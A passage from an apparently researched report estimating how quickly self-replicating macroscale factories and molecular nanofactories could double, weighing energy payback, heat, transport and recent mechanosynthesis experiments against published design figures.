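| Whole-economy doubling time | Automated US economy, wartime-style operation | 1.2 years (2.2 with consumption) | Full automation; otherwise unchanged technology |
| Whole-economy doubling time | Automated US economy, round the clock | 9 months (1.2 years with consumption) | No downtime at all |
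| Whole-economy doubling time | Robots and their factories | About 1 year, perhaps a few | Cheap and abundant AI labour |
| Construction schedule | Lunar industry built in stages | About 20 years to reach 156 or 40,000 tons | 12 or 41 tons landed from Earth |
| Construction schedule | Mercury solar collectors | 5 years per collector, 31 years in all | Early collectors power later ones |

Only the whole-economy figures can go directly into the overtaking formula. The differences among them hardly change the overtaking time if the follower doubles every week, but they change it a great deal if the follower is slower. For example, if the 1 kg follower in the earlier example doubles every six months, it needs 60 years to overtake a billion-ton leader that doubles every nine months, but only 26 years if the leader takes 2.2 years to double.

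Freitas and Merkle estimated that a macroscale seed would take two to 20 years to grow a millionfold. They doubted that investors would pay skilled operators for that long only to own a factory that might be nearly obsolete when finished. A government that wanted the Solar System's resources could be more patient, but it would face the same risk.

### Taking the numbers off Earth

The economy in Binder's model has air, water, roads and many specialised suppliers. It also has fossil fuels, although Binder calculates that building a capital stock five times today's would take more oil than remains. Fossil fuels aren't available in space. If the modelled economy runs on solar power with four-hour batteries, at costs expected for 2030, the rate falls from 0.79 to 0.45 even before accounting for construction lags. Without batteries, it is 0.68. A collector in constant sunlight wouldn't need batteries,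 but a factory at the lunar equator would need far more than four hours of storage. Metzger and colleagues assume that their equipment can run 70 per cent of the time near the lunar poles and 40 per cent closer to the equator. That difference alone reduces the industry's growth more than tenfold over the whole programme.

The poles also have ice, which in Metzger and colleagues' plan supplies hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen for plastics, rubber and rocket fuel. But the amount is limited, so they want the industry to move to the asteroid belt as soon as it can. The belt has water, carbon and metals, though the largest stores of ices and other volatile materials are farther from the Sun, and ships would have to carry supplies between these regions. Deliveries that take months or years would cause longer lags than the one month Binder allows for equipment.

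Metzger and colleagues think that operators on Earth can control robots on the Moon despite the two-and-a-half-second signal delay, with the robots copying movements from a simulation. The asteroid belt is too far away for this, so robots there would have to work with almost no human control. If robots took three times as long to assemble equipment, the mass launched from Earth would rise from 41 to 83 tons, unless the programme ran for another six to eight years.

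Repairs could be a greater problem for a slow industry than for a fast one. Freitas set aside about 0.09 per cent of his factory's mass a year for spare parts and workshops. In Binder's data, US equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value each year, though much of that loss is due to obsolescence rather than wear. Freitas's factory grows by only 1.3 per cent a year, so even a tenth of the US figure would stop most or all of its growth. An industry that would otherwise double every year could lose 10 per cent of its stock annually and still double in about 14 months.

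Binder's growth rate applies to any economy that uses the same processes in the right proportions, but a 100-ton seed can't include a small version of every American factory, because some machines work poorly below a certain size. In NASA's design, the smallest practical plant for leaching metals from soil with acid weighed about one ton. Freitas's formula called for only 111 kg of metalworking robots in the seed, so he rounded the figure up to a ton.

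Each part on such a list of equipment may require new tools, which have parts of their own. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, the list grows forever and closure is impossible unless each part adds, on average, fewer than one new part. Industry on Earth meets this condition with human labour, but nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

### What exists in late 2026

No macroscale factory can yet copy itself from raw materials. Freitas and Merkle describe a LEGO robot by Jackrit Suthakorn and Gregory Chirikjian that can copy itself, but only from ready-made parts. The robot does none of the mining, refining and part-making that would take up most of a real factory.

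Individual steps are further along. Metzger and colleagues field-tested lunar excavators and equipment that extracts oxygen from soil, including on Mauna Kea in Hawaii in 2008 and 2010. For factories on Earth, Binder points to a Tesla factory in Shanghai that workers built in 168 days. Robots are still too few and too limited to replace those workers. Forethought's note estimated in May 2025 that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had ever been produced, and the world's stock of all robots had taken six years to double.

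Some researchers are more optimistic. *Self replicating probes in SETI* describes the technology as "under development and imminent", partly because of a proposed way to 3D print neural network circuits. Printing circuits would fill one of the largest gaps in closure, but a factory would also have to make the printer and purify the materials used in printing.

Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) argues against such optimism. The few per cent of a factory's mass that designers usually leave to imports contains the hardest items to make, including semiconductors, precision bearings and sensors. Even wire insulation is difficult, since nearly all of it on Earth is plastic made from oil and gas. Glass fibre and ceramics can replace it, but they are brittle and heavy and need different production methods. NASA's designers planned to wrap aluminium wire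 in spun basalt, which would probably have the same drawbacks. The industry proposed by Metzger and colleagues could make plastics from polar ice, but it would then have to copy chemical plants as well.

Chips are the largest obstacle. A modern chip plant depends on tens of thousands of specialised inputs, and Centauri Dreams suggests that shrinking one to fit even a 100-ton seed "may be the entire problem". Metzger and colleagues propose making the first lunar chips much cruder than modern ones, which would simplify the plant.

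## Doubling times estimated for molecular manufacturing

Published replication times for molecular manufacturing range from about one second to half a day, compared with months or years for macroscale factories. The molecular figures are all calculated for machines that nobody has built, and they assume an outside supply of purified chemicals and power. Laboratory measurements exist for only a few of the chemical steps involved.

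### Why smaller machines copy themselves faster

If two robot arms move their tips at the same speed, the smaller arm finishes each movement sooner because its tip has less far to go. Eric Drexler, the engineer who set out the theory of molecular manufacturing in *Nanosystems* (1992), designed an arm whose tip travels 10 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) in a millionth of a second, a speed of only one centimetre per second. At that speed, a larger arm would take 100 seconds to move its tip one metre.

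Freitas and Merkle estimate that the arm contains about ten million atoms, and they allow two movements for each atom it places, one towards the workpiece and one back for the next atom. The arm could therefore, in 20 seconds, place as many atoms as it contains, if it never stopped or made a mistake.

For machines of one design, Freitas and Merkle expected replication time to be proportional to the machine's length, and so to the cube root of its mass. This holds only if the parts grow with the machine. An arm twice as long, working with parts twice as long, needs the same number of movements to copy itself, and each movement takes twice as long. If it still had to place single atoms, it would need eight times as many movements, and the copy would take 16 times as long. Freitas had conjectured in 1996 that a replicator works most efficiently on parts about the same size as its own parts.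 By that reasoning, a machine that starts from molecules should have molecule-sized parts.

### From molecules to large products

Phoenix calculated that a single fabricator placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to make a gram. A nanofactory would instead join the output of its many fabricators in stages, a process called convergent assembly. Small machines join blocks into larger blocks, larger machines join those, and so on. Freitas and Merkle describe a version by Ralph Merkle in which each stage doubles the block's length, so about 30 stages lead from a 1 nm block to a product a metre long. The larger machines work more slowly but handle far fewer pieces.

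Drexler's factory would take in a solution of small organic molecules. According to Freitas and Merkle, it would first sort and orient them. Mills, in which conveyor belts carry molecules past fixed stations, would then build them into blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre across, and programmable arms would assemble the blocks. After ten stages, the factory would deliver a 1 kg product about 20 cm across, roughly an hour after the molecules went in. Since the factory weighs about 1 kg, it could copy itself in an hour, if it can make all its own components. Drexler's summary claim, quoted in Rintamaki (2024), *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, was more cautious, saying that such systems could double capital stocks in less than 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours.

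The power this would take depends on how much energy the machinery recovers from each reaction. Freitas and Merkle cite Drexler's figure of about 10⁵ joules per kilogram for mills that recover nearly all of it. At a kilogram an hour, the mills would need only about 28 watts, not counting the rest of the factory.

Phoenix's nanofactory is slower and uses far more energy. Its basic unit is a fabricator 200 nm across that makes one block of its own size per production cycle. The factory joins these blocks eight at a time, in nineteen stages, into a 4 kg product about 10 cm across. The factory itself is almost a metre long and weighs 9.4 kg.

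Joining takes very little time, because the machinery only has to press blocks together. Phoenix estimated that moving them through all 19 stages would take a few seconds, so the length of a cycle is the time a fabricator needs to make one block. He based that time on a fabricator design by Merkle that needs 28 hours to place a billion atoms. Most of the delay came from controlling the machine with pressure pulses, and Merkle had calculated that the mechanism itself could run ten times faster. Phoenix settled on three hours, which he called "plausible, though not defensible". A solid block of 1.4 billion atoms would take nearer four hours at that speed. Merkle also told him that 15 minutes might be possible with careful engineering.

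The factory makes less than half its own mass in a cycle, and Phoenix allowed an extra cycle to replace blocks that radiation damages during construction. A copy therefore takes three or four cycles, or nine to 12 hours. More than a third of the fabricators are spares, also because of radiation. Phoenix assumed ordinary background radiation, so a factory in space would need more spares or thicker shielding.

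Making 4 kg in three hours would take about 200 kW. That is 5 × 10⁸ joules per kilogram, or 5,000 times Drexler's figure for mills. Phoenix allowed for friction, computing and energy lost in the reactions, then rounded the total up generously. If Drexler's factory used as much energy per kilogram, it would need 140 kW to keep making a kilogram an hour. Fast replication therefore depends on cheap energy and good cooling.

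Phoenix also estimated that growing a full nanofactory from a single fabricator would take a minimum of about 40 days, provided that every design worked the first time.

Neither design includes the production of its feedstock. Phoenix warned that very pure, complex chemicals may cost thousands of dollars per gram, and his factory would consume at least 4 kg of them every three hours. An industry in space would have to make these chemicals from rock or ice, and the whole system could double no faster than its mines and chemical plants.

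### Mills against general-purpose arms

Mills should copy themselves faster than arms, but they are less flexible. Freitas and Merkle compared a system made only of mills with one made only of arms, each starting from a seed of 5 × 10¹¹ atoms, which is about ten times the mass of a bacterium if the atoms are carbon. The mills copy themselves in one second and the arms in 40. To reach an output of 10²⁰ atoms (about 2 milligrams of diamond) a second, the mills need 28 seconds and the arms about 21 minutes.

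A mill and an arm each place half a million atoms a second in this comparison, but the arm contains 40 times as many atoms. It needs the extra machinery to move anywhere and do many different jobs, whereas each station in a mill performs a single operation. A factory of mills therefore needs different mills for each kind of part. Freitas and Merkle assumed 100 kinds. Phoenix avoided mills because nobody had worked out how many stations a complete factory would need, and the number might grow unpredictably as designers added the parts for everything besides the fabricators. Designers of macroscale factories face the same problem when every new part requires new tools.

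The fortyfold advantage also depends heavily on the speeds of the conveyor and the arm. Freitas and Merkle note that Drexler's figures were about three seconds for mills and five for arms, so the advantage could almost disappear. Both sets of times cover only the machinery that places atoms. Mills that made their own mass every second would use 100 kW per kilogram even at Drexler's very low figure for energy use, so they could hardly keep up that pace in bulk.

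### The quarter-power law

Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial replicators, some real and some only proposed. The trend line is

$$t = 1.78 \times 10^7 \, M^{1/4},$$

with *t* in seconds and *M* in kilograms. It gives about 53 minutes for a bacterium-sized replicator of 10⁻¹⁵ kg and nearly seven months for one of 1 kg. A nanofactory that copied itself in hours would be far below the line. In the table below, the trend times, and the mass of Phoenix's fabricator (taken as a solid diamond cube), are original calculations.

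| Proposed system | Mass | Time on the trend line | Time in the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix's fabricator | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg | 22 minutes | 3 hours |
| Phoenix's nanofactory | 9.4 kg | 1 year | 9–12 hours |
| Auxon | 20 kg | 14 months | 4.6 months |
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tons | 10 years | 1 year |
| Freitas's starship factory | 443 tons | 15 years | 54 years |

Freitas and Merkle wrote that the last three all lie close to the trend. They do on a graph that spans nearly 20 powers of ten, but the lunar factory is ten times faster than the trend and the starship factory almost four times slower. The designers of both factories chose the schedule in advance, so these two points are not evidence of how fast machines can copy themselves. The law is a finding about living things, and Freitas and Merkle said that whether it applies to machines "remains to be fully investigated".

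Under the cube-root rule, if a bacterium-sized machine copied itself in 1,000 seconds, a 1 kg machine of the same design would take 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years.

Both rules, however, concern the mass of a single replicator, not the total mass of a population. A kilogram of well-fed bacteria doubles as quickly as a milligram. Phoenix's nanofactory is more like a population than a large organism, since each fabricator makes a block of its own size in each cycle regardless of how many others there are. The fabricator is about eight times slower than the trend for its mass. The factory is roughly 700 to 1,000 times faster than the trend for its mass, but only because the comparison treats it as one replicator. Its walls, spares and assembly machinery lengthen the doubling time from the fabricator's three hours to between nine and 12, which seems a believable delay for fabricators working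 together.

Parallel structure alone isn't enough, though. Animals are also made of small units working side by side, yet large animals reproduce slowly. Freitas and Merkle cite a theory that this is due to the branching networks that carry energy and materials around the body. A nanofactory needs networks too, and Phoenix found that the pressure needed to push coolant through its narrow channels rises with the square of their length, so he divided the factory into eight slabs with separate cooling. In theory, this works at the scale of a metre. The parallel structure therefore justifies a replication time of hours for one well-supplied nanofactory, but an industry could keep that pace only if every new factory were supplied and cooled as well as the first.

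Freitas and Merkle also made an arithmetic error in their comparison with macroscale industry, writing that replicators with a replication time of 1,000 seconds could expand a millionfold in 200,000 seconds. A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings, so the correct figure is 20,000 seconds, or 5.6 hours. The correction slightly strengthens their case for small replicators.

### Biological benchmarks

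Bacteria are the fastest replicators anyone has measured. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (Mehta and Kondev, 2025) gives about 500 seconds as the shortest bacterial doubling time, based on theory and measurement. The fastest species they name, *Vibrio natriegens*, takes about 600 seconds, and the gut bacterium *E. coli* takes 1,200 seconds in a rich medium.

They explain the limit much as one would for Drexler's arm, by dividing the number of operations needed to make a copy by the number performed per second. Most of a fast-growing bacterium's dry mass is ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins. A ribosome's own proteins contain about 7,400 of the bonds that ribosomes form. The fastest known rate is about 20 bonds a second, so a ribosome needs at least 370 seconds to copy its own proteins.

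This doesn't rule out a different kind of machine being faster. Mehta and Kondev's estimate of the minimum doubling time from physical constants depends almost entirely on the energy barrier a reaction must cross. A barrier of 0.4 electronvolts gives 10 seconds, 0.5 gives 480 seconds, and 1 gives thousands of years.

Bacteria that grow this fast live in a rich medium that supplies ready-made amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Mehta and Kondev estimate that bacteria that must make their own amino acids grow only a tenth as much per joule. The surrounding water also brings food and carries away heat. Bacteria don't dig or crush rock, smelt metal, or build power stations and computers. Where energy is scarce, they can take much longer to double, and some in the deep-sea crust take years.

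Duckweed is a better benchmark for a whole industry, because it grows its own solar collectors and takes its carbon from the air. Its doubling time ranges from about 1.3 to 4.5 days. But it floats on water that supplies dissolved minerals, so it needs no strong stems or mining equipment. It also makes only more duckweed, whereas a follower's factories would have to make excavators, spacecraft and anything else the follower needed.

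In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar considered only animals with brains, because these might be capable of more complicated work. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they concluded that days or weeks is a reasonable limit on how fast robots could eventually double. A fly's brain shows that a fast replicator can respond to its surroundings, but the comparison is loose because flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, and neither could build the machines in a chip plant.

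Their other argument extends experience curves, the past cost trends they used to estimate how quickly growth would speed up. In a quick calculation, they found that the robot stock would be doubling in less than a day before robots filled the Earth. For the doubling time to fall from a year to a day, the growth rate must double about eight and a half times. If each of these takes three doublings of the robot stock, the stock must grow by a factor of about 50 million. If each takes one, the factor is only 365, and if each takes five, it is more than six trillion. The result depends on a learning rate that nobody has measured for self-replicating robots, and on costs continuing to fall long after today's designs have reached their limits. Still, it suggests that many small improvements might produce very short doubling times without a decisive invention.

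| System | Time | Basis | What others supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular mills | 1 second | Calculation | Purified molecules, power, cooling |
| General-purpose arms | 40 seconds | Calculation | Purified molecules, power, cooling |
| Drexler's 1 kg factory | 1 hour | Calculation | Purified molecules, power, cooling |
| Phoenix's nanofactory | 9–12 hours | Calculation from an assumed fabricator | Purified molecules, power, cooling |
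| Fastest bacteria | About 10 minutes | Measurement | Nutrients, water |
| Duckweed | 1.3–4.5 days | Measurement | Sunlight, air, water, minerals |
| Rats | About 6 weeks | Estimate for good conditions | Food made by other organisms |

The earlier overtaking examples use weekly doubling, which is at least 14 times slower than in Phoenix's design and somewhat slower than in duckweed. A week leaves some time for mining, purification and building power supplies, though nobody has shown that it is enough. If a follower could double every 9 to 12 hours from a 1 kg seed, it would match a leader with a billion tons of factories in 15 to 20 days.

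### Objections to feasibility

The best-known dispute is between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. Rintamaki, a student who reviewed *Nanosystems*, traces their public exchange from 2001 to 2003. Smalley argued that a machine couldn't control a chemical reaction atom by atom because its "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky. He said that controlling a reaction takes about ten atoms' worth of manipulators, which wouldn't fit into so small a space, and that an atom would cling to the manipulator when it was supposed to let go.

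Drexler replied that a reaction needs far fewer atoms at the tip, perhaps three, and that experimenters had already placed single atoms. Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the argument, but Rintamaki is openly enthusiastic about the technology. Drexler's examples showed only that some atoms can be moved in some circumstances. A factory would need a set of reliable reactions that together could make all its parts.

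Another problem, raised by the physicist Richard Jones in his book *Soft Machines*, is that heat makes all molecular machinery shake, so an arm might miss its target. Drexler's answer was to make the arms short and thick, and therefore stiff. Freitas and Merkle quote his claim that this could keep errors to one in a trillion operations. At that rate, about one in 700 of Phoenix's blocks would contain an error, and his factory has spare fabricators to cope with such failures. With one error per thousand operations, every block would contain more than a million errors.

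Rintamaki concluded that the book's mathematics holds up well enough to be interesting, even if the machines turn out slower or weaker than the book suggests. He listed five milestones: reactions controlled by mechanical force, three-dimensional structures, motors, assemblers, and finally an object large enough to see. He believed that experiments had reached the first milestone, and said he would remain sceptical about the last until he saw such an object.

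Planning has also been slow. The Nanofactory Collaboration, whose long-term aim was to build a diamond-like nanofactory, says the first comprehensive description of an experimental route to building one appeared in 2025.

### What experiments had demonstrated by 2026

IBM scientists arranged 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials in 1990, and a Japanese team used mechanical force to remove and replace single silicon atoms in 2003. The most relevant recent results come from the Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies. The overview *Mechanosynthesis* describes Freitas and Merkle as coauthors and conceptual contributors, so some of the people who proposed nanofactories are also helping to test the chemistry.

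The company's method reverses the usual arrangement of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which images a surface by measuring a tiny current between the surface and a sharp tip. Researchers rarely know the exact arrangement of atoms at the end of an ordinary tip. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) used a flat piece of silicon as the probe and scattered tall molecules of known structure on the surface below. Each molecule images the silicon above it and can react with it. With the voltage at zero, the team brought a chosen hydrogen atom up to a molecule and pulled the two apart. The molecule removed the atom in 27 of 28 trials.

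In May 2026, the company reported adding atoms as well as removing them. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes placing pairs of carbon atoms at prepared sites on a hydrogen-covered silicon surface. Of 197 attempts at a single site, 184 (93 per cent) succeeded. The team also made an X-shaped pattern of 18 carbon atoms and joined some pairs into chains of four. When they tried to complete a second chain beside the first, the success rate was 84 per cent.

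These experiments also show that Smalley's "sticky fingers" are a real problem, but one that chemists can control for at least a few reactions. After a carbon pair bonds to the silicon, it is still attached to its tool, and either bond may break when the tool is pulled away. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) calculated that the two bonds are almost equally strong. On bare silicon, the tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, and it often pulled out a silicon atom instead. These unpredictable results limited planned sequences to about five steps. On the surface that Cowie and colleagues had prepared, the same kind of tool nearly always released its carbon. Blue and colleagues then strengthened the bond between the tool and the carbon pair by replacing the germanium atom that held the pair with a carbon atom. The new tool kept its carbon and removed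 a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 kelvin instead of 4.

All three papers are preprints from one company, and the researchers identified most of the products by comparing microscope images with simulations. The largest structures contain at most a few dozen atoms and were built on or near a flat surface at very low temperature. At 93 per cent success per step, a sequence of nine steps has only about an even chance of finishing without an error. Each tool works only once, so the researchers must move the silicon to a fresh molecule for every new carbon pair. In Cowie and colleagues' procedure, they approach in steps of 0.05 nm and take an image after each one. Even if they could add a pair every minute, they would need about 1,300 years to build one of Phoenix's 200 nm blocks, which his fabricator would have to build in three hours.

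## How energy, heat and transport narrow the gap between the two

The replication times in molecular designs assume an external power supply. An industry that supplies its own power must also build power stations, and its other machines can't keep multiplying faster than the power stations do. This limits nanofactories as well as macroscale factories.

### The payback limit

Energy payback time is the time an energy system needs to deliver as much energy as it took to build. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make from raw materials and delivers 10 MJ a day, so its payback time is ten days. If the owners put all its output into new panels, each panel pays for a tenth of another one every day. The stock then grows at a continuous rate of at most 0.1 a day and needs at least 6.9 days to double. For a payback time $P$,

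$$r \le \frac{1}{P}, \qquad \text{doubling time} \ge P \ln 2 \approx 0.693\,P.$$

Energy spent on mines, robots or anything else lowers the rate further.

A young industry can escape the limit for a while by using existing power stations. One gigawatt would run 5,000 of Phoenix's 200 kW nanofactories. At 9 to 12 hours per copy, a single factory would become 5,000 in five or six days, and the owners would then need more power stations.

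This limit, which Binder examines in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, is severe with today's technology. In his model of an automated US economy, a power sector made of ordinary solar farms needs about 1.6 years to generate the electricity required to replace itself. Machine tool factories need about a month to make the machine tools required to replace themselves, and steelworks need under three weeks to make the steel.

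Better engineering can shorten the payback time but can't reduce it to zero. Turning ore into metal or oil into plastic requires a minimum amount of energy, the Gibbs free energy of synthesis. This minimum is the same for a nanofactory as for a conventional plant that starts from the same raw materials. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum.

### A power system built to last one year

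Most of the mass of a modern solar panel keeps it working outdoors for decades. An industry that doubles every few weeks benefits little from this durability, because nearly all its panels are new. Binder therefore designed every component to last one year. The panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Machines unroll it over the ground and staple it down. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light so well that half a thousandth of a millimetre is enough.

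A square metre of solar film takes 4.08 MJ to make and delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night at a sunny site, so it generates the energy used to make it in 28 hours. Including local cables and power converters raises this to 1.7 days. Adding batteries and 1,000 km of transmission raises it to 10.4 days. Nearly two-thirds of the energy needed to build that system goes into electrical equipment and about a sixth into panels. At this distance, leaving out the batteries raises the time slightly, to 12.3 days, because the lines must then carry the whole midday peak.

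The step from payback time to doubling time depends on what else the calculation includes:

| What the calculation includes | Highest growth rate (per year) | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| The power system alone | 35 | 7 days |
| The power system and its supply-chain lags | 29 | 9 days |
| The power system and the factories that make it, no lags | 20 | 13 days |
| The power system, the factories and all lags | 16 | 16 days |

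The first row is 0.693 times 10.4 days. The second accounts for energy used in smelting and assembly an average of 2.4 days before the panels deliver any. As with Binder's construction lags, a lag of $L$ multiplies the effective energy input by $e^{rL}$, so the growth rate $r$ must satisfy $rPe^{rL} = 1$.

The energy used to build factories matters more when industry grows quickly. If a smelter lasts for decades, the energy used to build it adds almost nothing to each ton of metal. But in an industry that grows at a rate $r$, the average age of the equipment is only $1/r$, so with fast enough growth that energy is spread over only a few weeks of output. Binder calculated a breakeven time for each type of plant, which is how long the plant must run before the energy embodied in its products equals the energy used to build it. An aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 million MJ to build, and its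 yearly output of 810 tons embodies 62 million MJ, so it breaks even in about 16 days.

He then multiplied each process's share of the payback time by its breakeven time, and added up the results for all 36 processes. The total, $C$, is 154 square days. Including the factories, the payback time becomes $P + rC$, and since $r$ can be at most one divided by the payback time,

$$C r^2 + P r = 1.$$

With $P$ = 10.4 days, this gives a rate of 0.054 a day, a payback time of 18.7 days and a doubling time of 13 days. Most factories also take two to three weeks to build, and the hottest take up to five weeks, which raises the doubling time to 16 days.

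The doubling time doesn't depend much on fast deliveries or unusually light factories. It would still be about a month or less if every link in the supply chain added 12 days, and 32 days if factories were as capital-intensive as today's. The components are less certain. Nobody yet produces the double-layered perovskite cells on a large scale, and the battery catalyst, which must last a year, has been shown to work only for hundreds of hours. Binder used the AI model Claude to help design the system and to estimate the size and construction time of the factories.

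These figures are limits on how fast energy production can grow, and the rest of the industry may grow more slowly. When Binder made energy free in his model of today's economy, the maximum growth rate rose only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling time of five and a half months. He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up with the new power system, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains.

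Shubov's figures suggest that metalworking could keep up as well. A machine that makes thin steel pipe produces its own mass in pipe in two days, and he estimates 12 to 20 days for the whole sequence of machines and robots between an ingot and a finished product. Freitas's 32-year figure for chip-making robots suggests that chip production would be much slower. The Effective Altruism Forum post that shared Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), included the comment that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is.

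### How much molecular manufacturing could save

Binder left nanotechnology out of the design but considered what it would change. He expects that a molecular industry would also take weeks to double if it had to store power overnight and send it across a country, because its batteries could hold no more energy than chemical bonds allow and its power lines would have the same electrical resistance as conventional ones. If it could do everything locally, the thickness of the solar panels would become the main limit, and he couldn't rule out doubling times of several days for energy production.

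His figures show why distance matters so much. With no batteries and no long-distance lines, the payback time is 1.7 days, but the doubling time is still 6.7 days because of the factories. If nanofactories were so productive that the resources needed to build them hardly mattered, the doubling time could fall to 1.2 days at best. With batteries and 1,000 km of lines, the same improvement would only shorten the doubling time from 13 days to 7. Even if every process then used the theoretical minimum of energy, the doubling time would be about 2.4 days at best.

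Published nanofactory designs aren't close to that minimum. Phoenix's factory would use about 500 MJ per kilogram of product, compared with 41 MJ for Binder's film. If it could make that film, it would need 5,000 square metres of panels, averaging 40 watts per square metre, to supply its 200 kW. The panels would weigh about 500 kg, more than 50 times as much as the factory. Producing 4 kg every three hours, the factory and its panels together would take 11 days to double. If the factory needed only a tenth of Phoenix's generous power figure, doubling would take about 31 hours. This original estimate leaves out batteries, cooling and feedstock production, so the real time would be longer in both cases.

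The gap between the technologies therefore depends on how good each becomes. If a nanofactory has to make its own panels and needs as much power as Phoenix allowed, it is only slightly faster than Binder's 16-day power system. Judged only by the half day it takes to copy itself, it would seem about 700 times faster than an economy that doubles every year.

### Cooling machines that work close together

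Most of the energy a factory uses turns into heat, and small machines seem well suited to getting rid of it because they have more surface for their mass. A cube a thousandth of a millimetre across has a million times as much surface per kilogram as a cube a metre across.

But this advantage lasts only while the machines are far apart, with cool water or air around each one. If $10^{18}$ of the tiny cubes fill a cubic metre, those in the middle can only pass heat to their neighbours, and all the heat must leave through the six square metres of outer surface, as it would from a solid block. An ocean could absorb the heat for a while, but a growing industry would eventually have to shed heat as fast as it produced it.

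The time a factory needs to make its own mass then depends on its overall shape. Suppose a ton of machinery as dense as water works in the shade in space at 27 °C and releases 40 MJ of heat for each kilogram it makes. A cube can radiate only 2.8 kW, so it needs 168 days to make its own mass. A sheet one centimetre thick can radiate 92 kW and needs five days. These times are the same for robots and nanomachines. Large factories can also spread out, as they mostly do on Earth, but nanomachines could work in much thinner layers. A layer one millimetre thick would need only 12 hours.

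Hot machinery needs a much lighter radiator. Shubov notes that a radiator's mass is inversely proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. He gives 2.5 to 4 kg of radiator for each kilowatt of heat from turbines that release potassium vapour at 520 to 670 °C. By the same rule, machinery at room temperature would need 200 to 240 kg per kilowatt, so one of Phoenix's 9.4 kg factories would need a radiator of 40 to 50 tons. A radiator as thin as Binder's film would weigh only about 20 kg, not counting the coolant, pumps and pipes that carry heat to it.

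### What changes in space

If Binder's film worked unchanged in constant sunlight in space, at Earth's distance from the Sun, and turned 25 per cent of that light into electricity, each square metre would deliver 340 watts. It would generate the 4.08 MJ used to make it in 12,000 seconds, or 3.3 hours.

This is not an estimate of how fast a space industry could double, because it covers nothing except the film. It leaves out:

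- the cables and power converters, and the factories, robots and chips needed to make the panels;
- mining and refining, including a supply of carbon for the plastic;
- radiators, and the pumps and coolant for any factory that isn't as thin as its panels;
- moving materials from the mine to the factory and panels from the factory to their orbits;
- damage from radiation and ultraviolet light, and all the delays between these steps.

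In a vacuum, the film would need neither staples nor moisture barriers, which account for a third of its energy. Heat need not be a problem if the industry is as flat as its panels. A thin black sheet at Earth's distance from the Sun that absorbs all the sunlight falling on it settles at about 58 °C, because it radiates heat from both faces. This is true even if machines on its surface use the electricity.

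How quickly the film produces the energy used to make it also depends on its distance from the Sun. At Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, sunlight is nearly eight times weaker than at Earth, and the same film would take about 26 hours. At Mercury's average distance, it would take only half an hour, but a black sheet there would reach about 260 °C, and Binder's plastics would melt.

Shubov doubts that an early lunar base could make solar cells, because the layers are less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. He would bring the cells from Earth and make only their glass covers on the Moon. His power stations for Mars and the asteroid belt are nuclear, and such designs don't seem to take much longer to generate the energy used to make them. Every multi-megawatt design in one list he cites weighs less than 20 kg per kilowatt. If the materials took 80 MJ per kilogram to produce,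 his figure for simple aluminium production, a station weighing 20 kg per kilowatt would generate that energy in about 19 days. This estimate excludes the fuel and the work of making the parts.

### The cost and delay of moving material

Getting material off a small body takes very little energy. Janhunen (2020), in *Terraforming the dwarf planet*, proposed lifting material from Ceres on a 1,024 km space elevator cable, which would take 0.054 MJ per kilogram. That is less than 1/700 of the energy needed to make the same mass of Binder's film.

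Moving the film across the Solar System can take much more energy than making it. Shubov's survey includes an electric lithium thruster with an exhaust speed of 44 km a second and an efficiency of 55 per cent. To change a kilogram's speed by 10 km a second, this engine would use about a quarter of a kilogram of propellant and roughly 450 MJ of electricity, 11 times as much as it takes to make a kilogram of the film. A fast-growing industry would therefore benefit from building close to its mines.

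Delays strengthen that conclusion. Janhunen notes that separate settlements in orbit around the Sun tend to drift apart until trips between them take several months. Suppose all new equipment spent three months in transit before it could start work. By the lag equation above, an industry that would otherwise double every four days would need 31 days, and one that would otherwise double every year would need about 14 months. The faster industry's advantage in doubling time would shrink from 91-fold to 14-fold.

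A follower could avoid most of this by staying at one asteroid, at least for a while. A body just over a kilometre across contains about $10^{12}$ kg, enough to match the billion-ton leader in the earlier examples. But if even a tenth of that mass became film, it would cover a million square kilometres, and the factories would have to send material across all of it. To keep everything local, the follower would have to divide its industry into many nearly independent patches, each with its own panels and machines.

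Starting on Earth would avoid many of these difficulties. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) concedes that robotic industry would be easier and cheaper to start on Earth. But it argues that industry there can't grow even tenfold without greatly harming ecosystems, whereas machines in space can work in places that no living thing needs. A follower might therefore develop its seed on Earth and then expand in space.

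### A slow leader and an improved one

Binder's thin power system is a macroscale technology, so the leader could build it too. A leader that also redesigned its factories for speed might double much faster than once a year. Suppose the follower starts with a 1 kg seed that doubles every four days, in line with Binder's "several days" for a fully local industry, and the leader has $10^{12}$ kg. With these assumed doubling times, the overtaking formula gives:

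| Leader's doubling time | Overtaking time | Leader's growth in that time | Each side's stock when they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 161 days | 1.4-fold | 1.4 × 10¹² kg |
| 32 days | 182 days | 52-fold | 5 × 10¹³ kg |
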